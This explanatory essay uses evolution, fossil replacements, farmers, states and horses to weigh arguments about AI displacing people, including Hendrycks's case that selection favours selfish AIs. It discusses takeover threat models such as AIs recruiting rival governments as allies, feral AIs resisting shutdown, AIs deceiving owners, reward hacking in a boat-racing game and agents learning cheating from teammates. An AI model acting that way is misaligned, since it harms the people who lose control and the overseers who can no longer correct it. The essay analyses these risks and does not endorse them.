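Another reply is that human intelligence has been a great success by the standard of natural selection. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He adds that archaeologists have found no ruins of other intelligent species that stopped reproducing because they became too intelligent. He argues that if AI served its makers as well as people have served their genes, the result would be as good as our most optimistic hopes.

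Several readers answered that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, rather than large numbers as such. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 2% more offspring than everyone else, but reduces everybody's offspring by 10% once the whole population has it. Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads. A previously stable population then shrinks by about 8% a generation, possibly until it dies out.

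Cannell replied that species and groups compete too, and that humans have not failed by any reasonable measure. He is right that people are numerous, and the readers are right that few people try to spread their genes as widely as they could. The disagreement is hard to settle because evolution has no aims by which to judge the result. AI developers can define failure by their own aims, without relying on biology.

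Human success also may not last. Birth rates in many countries are now below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman. Selection could eventually correct this by favouring people who want larger families, but even with a 10% advantage per generation, a rare gene for wanting more children would need about 1,800 years to reach half the population. Contraception, by contrast, changed family life within a century. The speed that made culture so powerful also leaves genes little time to respond. AI developers would face the same problem if their systems changed much faster than they could retrain them.

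### What developers can do that natural selection could not

Selection acted on genes, which shape the drives that guide each person's learning, but it did not train anyone's adult goals directly. Pope argues that people today are therefore more like a new AI trained from the start in the new setting than an AI trained in one setting and released into another. If so, contraception is weak evidence of how a finished model will behave after release. His reply is less reassuring about systems that keep learning. The comparison in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* fits those better. In it, a designer gives early humans sensible drives, leaves them alone for 100,000 years and returns to find ice cream, video games and birth control.

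Carlsmith points to another difference. Natural selection could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because nobody had the concept. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean early in training, so these concepts are more likely to shape their motives. Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can understand a concept without caring about it, and Soares expects models to answer moral questions well without being any safer.

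Developers also choose what to reward, so *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to domestication. (Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors.) Breeders have made dogs friendlier to people than wolves are, but they get only what they select for. According to the essay, training a chatbot to please its users can lead it to confirm their delusions, and a superintelligent dog might prefer to replace us with better owners.

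Training can store more information in a model than natural selection could store in a genome, and people draw opposite conclusions from this difference. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the results of natural selection had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA (3 billion letters at two bits each), whereas training can adjust billions or trillions of numbers at every step. They think the small genome favoured simple solutions, such as making people really care about their friends, while a model has room to imitate friendship in countless situations without caring. The essay on breeding presents the extra capacity as a reason for hope, because it lets a model represent human values in detail. Capacity alone can't settle this disagreement, so researchers have to study how trained models behave and what happens inside them.

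Direct evidence of this kind now deserves more weight than the analogy. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution to estimating a current war's casualties from the average of past wars when battlefield reports are available. Carlsmith adds that people who count a model's bad behaviour as evidence of danger should also count good behaviour as evidence of safety.

Pope goes further, arguing that once we understand why human abilities jumped, and see that the cause is absent from AI, we should not cite evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will develop. Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. He has a point, since explaining one event in human history does not make the rest of that history irrelevant. Evolution is still a real example of selection for one thing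 producing minds that want another, but we cannot estimate from one example how often to expect the same result.

### Whether AI now has something like culture

In 2023 Pope wrote that AI progress could still speed up dramatically in two ways, if AI systems did AI research or if they gathered new training data for themselves. He expected AI research by AI systems to cause a sharp upturn at around the time they contributed more to it than people did. Anthropic estimates that its models led about a quarter of its AI research and development in August 2026, so AI had probably not reached that point even at Anthropic.

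AI that improves AI is not really an analogue of culture. People have taught one another for tens of thousands of years without being able to redesign their brains, so this feedback could be stronger than anything in human history. Yudkowsky and Soares's nuclear reaction is a better model for it than their chimpanzees. Suppose each improvement leads to *r* further improvements of the same size. The total from one original improvement is then

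1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*), if *r* is below 1.

When *r* is 0.5 the total is 2, and when *r* is 0.9 it is 10. When *r* is 1 or more, the process continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips or slow experiments. A gradual rise in *r* could therefore have a sudden effect. But *r* depends on how hard AI research is, and we can't learn that from the history of human evolution.

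Learning between AI agents is much closer to culture. An agent may solve a problem during a task and then lose the solution when the task ends, because the work does not change the underlying model. In this respect it resembles Pope's animals. Unlike most animals, however, agents now have ways to pass on what they learn. They can leave notes for later agents, and developers can train new models on records of earlier work. In Sumer Vaid's experiments of November 2026, agents picked up cheating from their teammates.

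AI probably has less lost learning to recover than humans did. Pope's figure for humans comes from multiplying 1.2 billion updates by the one part in 10,000 that culture keeps. As an illustration, if a company used ten times as much computing to run a model as to train it, and the model's successors could keep a tenth of what it learned in use, then learning in use would add as much as training does (10 × 0.1 = 1) and double the pace. That would matter a great deal commercially, but it is far less than a 100,000-fold increase. The calculation leaves out any feedback, and computing is only a rough measure of learning.

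Pope considered it riskier for AI to gather its own training data than to do AI research, because a model's values come more from its data than from its design. He was optimistic about the research, and expected none of eleven recent capability advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the eight safety techniques he listed. He also proposed testing randomly chosen pairs of advances and techniques. People made those eleven advances, so developers would need to repeat the test on advances made by AI.

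Unlike natural selection, developers can intervene while the learning is under way. They can read what agents write to one another, delete bad ideas and decide which records the next model learns from. But they keep this advantage only as long as they can check the material as fast as agents produce it.

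## What fossils and human history show about displacement

Forecasts that AI will displace people often assume that older forms usually give way once better ones arrive. Fossils give this assumption little support. Palaeontologists have found a few likely cases of one group of animals displacing another through competition, but some of the most famous replacements followed disasters that the newcomers did not cause. Human history has clearer cases. Farmers took land that others had used, states took away others' independence, and engines took over work that others had done. The losses differed, and some of the losers could do far more about them than others.

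### Clams and brachiopods

Brachiopods are two-shelled sea animals that look like clams and filter food from the water as clams do, but the two groups are not closely related. Brachiopods dominated the seabed for more than 200 million years, and clams dominate it now. The nineteenth-century naturalist Louis Agassiz thought this showed that clams were superior, and textbooks later made the change their standard example of one group gradually replacing another through competition.

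Gould and Calloway (1980), in *Clams and brachiopods*, compared the number of clam and brachiopod genera (groups of closely related species) through time. They found that clams overtook brachiopods because of a single event rather than gradually. The mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, devastated brachiopods and did relatively little to clams. Before and after it, the two numbers tended to rise and fall together. If clams had been displacing brachiopods, the number of brachiopod genera should have fallen as the number of clam genera rose.

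A moderate difference in extinction rates is enough to produce such a switch. *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods* (Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues, 2023) estimates that brachiopods died out at almost double the rate of clams during the crisis. If the crisis lasted long enough to remove half of the clam genera, twice the extinction rate would leave a quarter of the brachiopod genera (½ × ½). If it lasted three times as long, one in 8 clam genera would survive, but only one in 64 brachiopod genera.

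In 2015 the biologist Lee Hsiang Liow and two colleagues re-examined whether clams displaced brachiopods. Their method tests whether changes in one series help to predict later changes in another. They found that clam extinctions predicted the appearance of new brachiopods, which suggests that clams had been holding brachiopods back. Guo and colleagues reply that brachiopod extinctions predicted new brachiopods too. Both groups suffered in the same disasters and recovered afterwards, so it is hard to tell whether the loss of clams made any difference.

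Guo and colleagues ran their own test on about 332,000 fossil records, covering 2,484 genera of clams and 3,427 of brachiopods. For the period around the switch, they compared the rates at which genera appeared and died out with possible causes such as sea temperature, predators and the variety of clams. New brachiopod genera appeared more slowly when there were many kinds of clam, as expected if the two groups competed. But new clam genera also appeared more slowly at those times, and the pattern vanished in periods without a mass extinction. The brachiopod orders that survived the Permian crisis eventually regained their earlier variety, even though they still lived alongside clams.

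Heat explains part of the difference. The seas became extremely warm after the extinction. Clams diversified immediately, while brachiopods took about two million years longer and diversified mainly as the water cooled. Clams could therefore benefit from being hardier without taking anything from brachiopods.

Still, the animals do sometimes compete. In cage experiments, mussels raised the death rate of brachiopods, especially when predators were absent. Guo and colleagues conclude that such local competition had a negligible effect over millions of years. However, their data are counts of kinds of animal, not individuals. Clams vastly outnumbered brachiopods soon after the extinction. A group can keep much of its variety while losing most of its members, and for people worried about AI, the number of members matters more than the variety.

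### How often competition explains a replacement

*The role of species competition in biodiversity* (Packham, 2015) describes two ways one group can replace another. In passive replacement, the newcomers cannot spread until the established group declines for some other reason, as mammals spread after an asteroid killed the large dinosaurs. In active displacement, the newcomers cause the decline by taking limited resources. Passive replacement could be a precedent for machines inheriting the world after a nuclear war, but not for machines pushing people aside.

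The palaeontologist Michael Benton, who later worked on Guo and colleagues' study, looked for active displacement among the families of land vertebrates, from amphibians to mammals. He plotted when each family lived and sorted them by habitat, diet and region, since a family could hardly have displaced another that lived elsewhere or ate different food. His results did not support competition as a general explanation. The number of families grew mostly as vertebrates moved into new habitats and took up new diets. The test can overstate competition, because even families that shared a habitat and a diet may have had enough food for both.

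The North American dog family is a more likely example of displacement. It appeared about 40 million years ago and split into three subfamilies. Only one survives, the one that includes wolves, foxes and pet dogs. In *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids*, Silvestro, Antonelli and colleagues (2015) tested whether competition, climate or changes in body size best explained the losses. They used about 1,500 fossils from 120 dog species. They compared these with 744 fossils from 115 species of cats, bears and other carnivores (Alisson, 2015, *Competition for resources caused extinction of canid lineages*).

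Competition explained the losses best. The oldest subfamily of dogs declined as another, the bone-crushing dogs, evolved larger bodies and probably began to hunt similar prey. Cats arrived from Eurasia about 20 million years ago, and as their variety grew, both subfamilies lost species faster and produced fewer new ones. The bone-crushers, which had included 30 to 40 species, disappeared about 4 million years ago. Cats had no apparent effect on the surviving subfamily, perhaps because its members lived differently.

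Later work has weakened part of this account. Graciotti and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation*, measured competition more directly, by how much dog species overlapped in time, place and way of life. They found that competition slowed the formation of new species early in the family's history, but they found no link with extinction. They measured competition only among dogs, so cats could still have helped drive the two lost subfamilies extinct.

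Even direct evidence of contests may not explain what happens to a whole group. Bryozoans are tiny animals that live in colonies, often forming crusts on rocks and shells. When colonies of two bryozoan groups, cheilostomes and cyclostomes, meet, the cheilostomes usually grow over the cyclostomes. Cheilostomes have also overtaken cyclostomes in number of species and genera. Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021), in *When fossil clades 'compete'*, used 40,190 fossil records from the past 150 million years to look for a connection. The worldwide rates at which genera in the two groups appeared and died out influenced each other, but these rates had no detectable causal link with the changing share of each group's species in local communities.

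Nobody can therefore say what fraction of past replacements were displacements. Liow and Quental (2025), in *Biotic interactions and their consequences for macroevolution*, point out that regional and global studies often do not check whether the supposed competitors interacted. Some displacements have probably gone unproved because of this. The fossils do show that one group did not necessarily displace another just because it came later and became more common.

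### Oxygen as a waste product

A newcomer can also do harm without competing for anything. Cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water, release oxygen as waste. *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* puts their likely origin at 3.2 to 2.8 billion years ago, several hundred million years before oxygen built up in the air. Until then, life had evolved almost entirely without oxygen, which damages cells without defences against it.

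Geologists can date the rise of oxygen in the air from minerals that oxygen destroys. According to *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, grains of pyrite and uraninite in old river deposits show that the air once held less than 0.016% of today's oxygen. These grains disappear from the record around 2.4 billion years ago, and beds of rusty red rock appear on land.

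It is much harder to tell what the oxygen did to earlier life. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the resulting extinction one of the most disastrous biological events in the planet's history. But *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* finds that evidence of mass extinction among the microbes of the time "remains scant", although it considers mass deaths a reasonable inference. Microbes leave few fossils, and those fossils rarely show whether a species needed to avoid oxygen.

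The two accounts also differ on how much oxygen there was. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* says it rose to about today's level around 2 billion years ago. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* gives only 1% to 5% of today's level between 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago, with roughly modern levels arriving 500 to 600 million years ago. A slow rise would have given some microbes time to evolve defences and others time to retreat. The second paper also reports far more kinds of microbe in a modern habitat without oxygen than in the water above it. This fits the idea that oxygen shut older lineages out of most of the surface, and it shows that many of their descendants are still alive.

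Bacteria in general have done very well. In a 2018 census of life by weight, Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that bacteria contain about 35 times as much carbon as all animals together. Microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen survive in mud, deep underground and in the guts of animals. Some, including certain microbes that make methane, live inside the cells of larger organisms that also avoid oxygen. But none of these microbes regained the open surface.

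A machine economy that did not need clean air or farmland would have no reason of its own to preserve them. It could ruin both without competing with people for anything, much as cyanobacteria harmed other microbes by releasing oxygen. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, suggests instead that machines might leave the Earth to people, because they don't need oxygen or food and could go elsewhere in the solar system for energy.

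### Farmers and foragers in Europe

Farming reached south-eastern Europe from what is now Turkey around 6500 BC and Britain around 4000 BC. Archaeologists long disagreed about whether migrants had brought farming or local hunter-gatherers had learned it. DNA from ancient skeletons has shown that migrants brought it to most of Europe. In 2019 Selina Brace and colleagues compared 6 hunter-gatherers from Britain with 67 people who lived there after farming arrived. The later group descended mostly from the migrants and had little ancestry from British hunter-gatherers except in western Scotland.

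Farmers elsewhere absorbed more of the people they met. Mark Lipson and colleagues reported in 2017 that the first farmers in Hungary, Germany and Spain had little forager ancestry, often below 10%, but that the share later rose to 20% or more in some areas. Foragers must have survived nearby for many generations. At one German cave site, Ruth Bollongino and colleagues found evidence that people who lived largely on fish had coexisted with farmers for about 2,000 years.

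A small share of ancestry does not by itself prove that foragers died in large numbers. Imagine a region with 10,000 foragers, whose number stays the same, and 1,000 newly arrived farmers, whose number grows by 20% a generation. After 25 generations, or about 600 years, there are

1,000 × 1.2²⁵ ≈ 95,000 farmers.

Foragers can fall to less than a tenth of a population without declining in number, if farmers multiply faster. Farmers also cleared forests and occupied good land, so forager numbers probably did fall in many places. But ancient DNA can't show whether the foragers' share shrank because foragers died, had few children, or were outnumbered by faster-growing farmers.

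Foragers clearly lost control of the land, and with it a way of life that almost disappeared from Europe. Their descendants survived as part of farming societies. Farmers could be displaced too. Starting around 2400 BC, migrants from continental Europe replaced about 90% of the ancestry of Britain's population within a few centuries, according to a 2018 study by Iñigo Olalde and colleagues. These migrants also farmed, so farming survived the displacement of most of the people who had brought it, much as AI built by one company could survive that company.

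### States and stateless societies

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that about 3,000 years ago the world had some 600,000 politically independent communities. World population was perhaps 50 million, so they averaged about 80 people each. The United Nations now has 193 members, which average more than 40 million people each. Carneiro's number is an extrapolation, but even if it is ten times too high, there were about 300 times as many independent communities then as there are UN members now.

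Independent communities became far rarer while the human population grew more than a hundredfold. Most communities that came under a state were absorbed. They kept their members, and often their language and religion, but lost the power to make war, judge crimes or refuse taxes. Rulers usually had a reason to keep conquered people alive, because they wanted taxes, labour and military service from them.

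Where settlers wanted land more than labour, the results could be far worse. Estimates of Australia's Aboriginal population when British colonists arrived in 1788 range from about 300,000 to more than 750,000. By the 1920s, disease, violence and the loss of land had reduced it to fewer than 100,000. Numbers have since recovered, and Australia's statistics bureau counted about 984,000 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in 2021. But they now make up 3.8% of the population and govern only a few of their own affairs, so a loss of control can last much longer than a loss of numbers.

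Some people avoided states for a long time. The political scientist James Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that many communities in the highlands of South-East Asia descend from people who fled taxes, forced labour and conscription in the valleys. Some historians think he exaggerates, since hill communities also traded with valley states and sometimes copied them. But he makes a good case that rough country protected its inhabitants only while it was expensive to govern. After 1945, roads, aircraft and telephones made governing it much cheaper. A refuge from AI would have the same weakness if it depended on tasks that are merely expensive for machines to do.

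### Horses and engines

Engines at first created more work for horses, which carried goods to and from railway stations. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, three-quarters of a century after the first public steam railway opened. By 1924 there were fewer than 2 million. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1918 to about 3 million in 1960.

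Clark argues that a horse could always have found work at some price, but that once lorries and tractors were cheap enough, this price no longer covered its feed. At the peak, American farmers used roughly a quarter of their cropland to feed horses, and most of that land later grew food for people and other livestock.

The number of horses fell because people controlled their reproduction. The American decline averaged about 5% a year. If a working horse lives for 20 years, about 5% die of old age each year, so owners could have produced this decline just by breeding no replacements. In practice they bred some replacements and sent many horses to slaughter. Horses already had no control before the decline, and owners still decide how many horses there will be. The United States now has nearly 7 million, kept mostly for riding, racing and company.

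### What AI writers take from these cases

Economists compared workers with horses long before today's AI. In 1983 the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief predicted that people's role in production would shrink as that of horses had when tractors arrived. The British figures support one part of his warning, that rising demand for workers in the early decades of a technology doesn't show that they are safe. Anyone who had judged horses' prospects in 1900 by the previous seventy years would have been badly wrong.

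In their 2015 essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study the economics of technology, accepted that wages could fall. But they stressed that people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote for a share of what the machines produce. People also decide whether to build the machines at all, which none of those displaced in the earlier cases could do.

| Older party | What it could do about the newcomer | Whether it decided if the newcomer was made |
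|---|---|---|
| European foragers | Fight, move away, marry in or take up farming | No |
| Stateless peoples | Fight, flee, negotiate or form states of their own | Seldom |
| Working horses | Almost nothing | No |
| People facing AI | Regulate it, own it, tax it or refuse to use it | Yes, though a few people decide far more than the rest |

Other writers prefer human conquests as a precedent. In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru to argue that a small group with a modest technological advantage can take over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with only about 500 soldiers. But smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war, and tens of thousands of local allies fought on his side, so his success is weaker evidence for the power of technology than if his soldiers had won alone. The allies are the more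 useful part of the precedent, because an AI system that wanted power might not have to defeat humanity if rival governments or companies were willing to help it against one another.

The Scientific American article draws on biology instead, and its main argument is about competition. It imagines two AI-run countries whose people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country focuses on pleasing its people, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second grows more powerful, may conquer the first and may eventually dispense with its own people. The article therefore advises humans to stay economically relevant.

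The generous country falls behind faster if its people cost more to support. Suppose an economy grows by 10% a year if it reinvests everything, and proportionally less if it spends some of its output on people. After a century, a country that spends nothing on people is about 10% larger than one that spends 1% of its output on them, but about 100 times as large as one that spends half. A country might well survive the smaller disadvantage, especially with allies or a defensible border. Competition therefore threatens luxury for everyone much sooner than it threatens everyone's survival, at least while people remain cheap to support.

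According to the article, the past also offers some comfort, since bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, and new forms of life often open up new ways of living without closing the old ones. But bacteria are a poor model for people because they are tiny, reproduce quickly and can live almost anywhere. People are more like large animals that need a lot of land, and those have fared much worse beside humans.

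The advantages people have over horses, such as owning shares and voting, would not protect everyone equally. The poorer half of American households owns about 1% of the country's company shares, so if wages collapsed, they would depend almost entirely on their votes to get any part of what machines produce.

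## The argument that natural selection will favour AIs over humans

Competition between countries could leave less money for people, and it could also determine which AI systems spread. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selfish systems will tend to spread and that people will lose control to them. Boudry and Friederich reply that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and can choose obedient ones. They are right that competition need not favour selfishness, but their reply works only if people choose which systems spread and can tell obedient systems from those that merely seem obedient. AI now does enough of the work of developing AI to weaken the first condition, and people have never been able to reliably tell the two kinds of system apart.

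### Hendrycks's premises

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between states does much of the selecting, and it weakens safety measures.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. The processes that make animals and people altruistic work poorly between AIs and humans.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Careful developers cannot prevent this by themselves, because others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete theirs.

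Few people dispute the first premise. Hendrycks expects many different AI systems, since an army, a bank and a household want different things from them. Even when developers train a new system from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Some systems attract more users and are copied more often.

To support the second premise, Hendrycks tells a story about companies that start by using AI to write emails, then let it plan advertising campaigns, and eventually give it bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. They check its work carefully at first, but stop after months without a mistake because checking costs money. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind.

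His historical evidence is the shift from programmed AI to AI that learns. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that its programmers could read. Developers later moved to learning systems because they performed better, although nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions. The shift shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but a system can be hard to understand without being selfish. Learning also made AI easier to control in some ways. People can ask a language model to be tactful, and nobody could have written that rule for Deep Blue.

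The third premise uses "selfish" in a biologist's sense. A behaviour is selfish if it spreads an individual's information at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear. By the same definition, an AI system that takes over a person's job has often behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a worker. Hendrycks also gives the example, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats, of an AI that helps people to build more capable but less understandable AIs.

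This definition is too broad to support the conclusion on its own. A spreadsheet program that replaced bookkeepers would count as selfish, but nobody expects it to deceive its owner or seize power. Hendrycks needs a further reason to think deception and power-seeking will spread.

His best reason is that an AI with weak principles has more options. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. If an illegal scheme earns £1 million and carries a 5% chance of a £10 million fine, it makes an average profit of £500,000, and the second AI can take it. But if the chance of a fine is 40%, the scheme loses £3 million on average, and the law-abiding AI does better. The advantage of weak principles therefore depends on how well people enforce the rules.

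### Why altruism might not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of altruism. Vampire bats, for example, feed blood to hungry members of their group. Hendrycks goes through the main explanations for altruism and argues that none of the mechanisms they describe would make AI systems kind to people.

One explanation for why animals help each other is reciprocity. An animal helps those who are likely to return the favour, or gains a good reputation by helping others. This works only if the other side has something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks an AI far more capable than people would have as little reason to cooperate with us.

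Another is kinship. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. People and AI systems have no common ancestry, so *r* is effectively zero and no benefit is large enough. Copies of one AI model are almost identical, so if kinship matters at all, it should make them favour one another.

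Competition between groups can also reward cooperation within them. But a group of very capable AIs would gain little by including people, and chimpanzees that help their own troop can be vicious to outsiders.

Finally, more intelligent systems might be more moral. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, acting on those truths would be good for people, and AIs that knew them would obey them. An AI trying to maximise pleasure in the world might replace people with machines that produce pleasure more efficiently.

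He is right that relying on any of these would be reckless. But his list leaves out selective breeding, which made dogs friendlier than wolves even though dogs are not our relatives. Reciprocity may also last longer than he suggests, since AI systems still need people to make chips and supply electricity.

### Price's equation

Hendrycks supports his first premise with an equation that George Price, an American scientist working in London, published in 1970. It divides the change in the average of any trait into two parts:

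change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + E(*w* × *d*) / *W*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and *W* is the average of *w*. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The difference in the trait between an individual's copies and the individual is *d*, and E means the average over all individuals. The first part is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes during copying.

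Suppose half of all AI systems have a self-interest of 0 and leave 1.0 copies each. The other half have a self-interest of 1 and leave 1.2 copies. Average self-interest is 0.5 and *W* is 1.1. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z*, minus the product of the two averages:

(1.0 × 0 + 1.2 × 1) / 2 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05

Selection alone therefore raises average self-interest by 0.05 / 1.1, or about 0.045.

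Now suppose developers retrain every copy of a selfish system, which lowers its self-interest by 0.1. The second part becomes

(1.2 × −0.1) / 2 / 1.1 ≈ −0.055.

Together the two parts lower the average by about 0.009. The selfish type has still grown from 50% to almost 55% of the population, but each of its members is less selfish than before.

If developers retrain only half of the selfish copies, the second part shrinks to about −0.027 and average self-interest rises by 0.018. They have to retrain five out of six to keep it from rising. This is why Hendrycks worries that a few careless developers could undo the work of the rest.

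The result also depends on the assumption that selfish systems leave more copies. If customers prefer the unselfish type, so that it leaves 1.2 copies and the selfish type 1.0, selection lowers average self-interest by 0.045 and reinforces the retraining. Price's equation holds in both cases. The direction of selection is as uncertain as its intensity, although Hendrycks writes that intensity is the only remaining question once the basic conditions hold.

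### Remedies

Some of Hendrycks's remedies correct individual systems, as retraining does in the example. He wants developers to choose training goals more carefully, because AI systems exploit badly chosen ones. In one boat-racing game, an AI learned to keep circling and hitting the same three targets, which earned more points than finishing the race. He also proposes an artificial conscience, a separate component that blocks a system's immoral actions. Other tools he proposes would search inside a model for signs of deception.

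He suggests a "moral parliament" to avoid committing an AI to one view of morality. The AI would simulate delegates for several moral theories, perhaps 40% for one and 30% for each of two others, and act on the deal they reached. For example, delegates who cared only about total happiness might agree not to replace people in return for a promise to make them as happy as possible.

Other remedies would change which systems succeed. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aircraft and negotiate treaties that limit military uses. AI systems could also form a coalition to restrain any single system that tried to seize power. He calls this coalition a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's term for the state. He admits that it would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and would be disastrous if it turned against people.

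He also advises against giving AIs rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems survive. To make this fair, he wants developers to avoid building AIs that can suffer. The two proposals make sense together, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether an AI can suffer, so developers could build one that can without knowing it.

Hendrycks hopes that several imperfect safeguards will cover one another's gaps. But by his argument, the most important remedy is cooperation between companies and between states to reduce competition, because any safeguard that costs money puts its user at a disadvantage until rivals adopt it too.

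### Degrees of being Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that very different processes do too. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which places each case on several scales instead of asking whether it counts as evolution. Most computer viruses copy themselves but never mutate, so they are a marginal case. AI development is far from the typical biological case on several of these scales.

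| Scale | Typical biological case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Small and undirected | Often large and planned |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Almost perfect, so most changes are deliberate |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, buyers and regulators choose |

Not all of these differences are reassuring. Borrowing between rival systems could spread a harmful trait as quickly as a useful one, and large changes give people less time to notice a problem. Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Even if variants arose at random, whoever chose among them would largely determine the result.

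They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. His first premise uses the broad sense, which includes dog breeding. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and other wild animals, which evolved without anyone choosing which of them would breed.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is unhelpful here, because competition largely dictates what people choose. In his view, a company that picks the most competitive AI is just carrying out natural selection.

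This defence only partly succeeds. Competition does limit people's choices, but it does not always push them towards selfish systems. Dairy farmers compete fiercely on price but prefer calm cows, because aggressive ones injure workers and slow milking. The traits that competition favours depend on who pays, what they can observe and what the law punishes.

### AI as a domesticated lineage

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still domesticated, because people control their reproduction. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild. Developers can also abandon a model that shows signs of deceit or a desire for power.

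They also warn against confusing selfish genes with selfish organisms. People breed cocker spaniels because they like floppy ears. Saying that the spaniels' genes manipulate people into breeding more of them by producing floppy ears adds nothing to this explanation, and it does not mean that the dogs are selfish. Likewise, an AI that spreads because it is helpful need not have any interest in spreading.

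They point to aviation to show that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they do not trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They also cite nuclear power, which now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources, even counting the major accidents, although some early critics expected competition to wear down its safety standards.

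Hendrycks also cites aviation as a model for regulation. He reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years, but adds that the industry wrote its rules "in blood", after fatal accidents. He wants rules for AI before accidents happen.

When an airline neglects safety, its passengers share the danger, and investigators can usually find out why an aircraft crashed. An AI system, however, could harm people who never chose to use it, in ways that nobody traces back to it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also has many more uses than aircraft, and so more ways to fail, and that engineers understand it less well. They answer the second point by noting that people bred animals and crops for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

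Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity, however, has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention analysts who blame excessive safety rules for holding the industry back. Regulators kept reactors safe only because governments were willing to accept slower growth, and governments that see AI as a race may not be willing to do the same.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AIs went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, selection would favour those that resisted being switched off. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined an extreme version, in which an army walls off a huge jungle and lets millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes them. Boudry responded to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in Quillette in May 2026. His article, *Why AI Is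 Not About to Go Feral*, argues that feral AI is further off than they suggest.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems designing their own successors would choose deliberately, so selection would not be blind and would not favour selfishness as it does in the wild. That may be true, but people would still have lost control of the selection. The successors would suit the AI's criteria, which might be bad for people even if they did not favour selfishness.

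### How much of the selecting people still do

Boudry and Friederich wrote that human designers made every decision to launch, change or abandon an AI system. Anthropic provides the best-documented test of that claim. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

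These figures have two limitations. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26%, so the estimate partly reflects AI's judgement of its own role. Writing code is also different from deciding what to build. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing goals.

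That gap has been closing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

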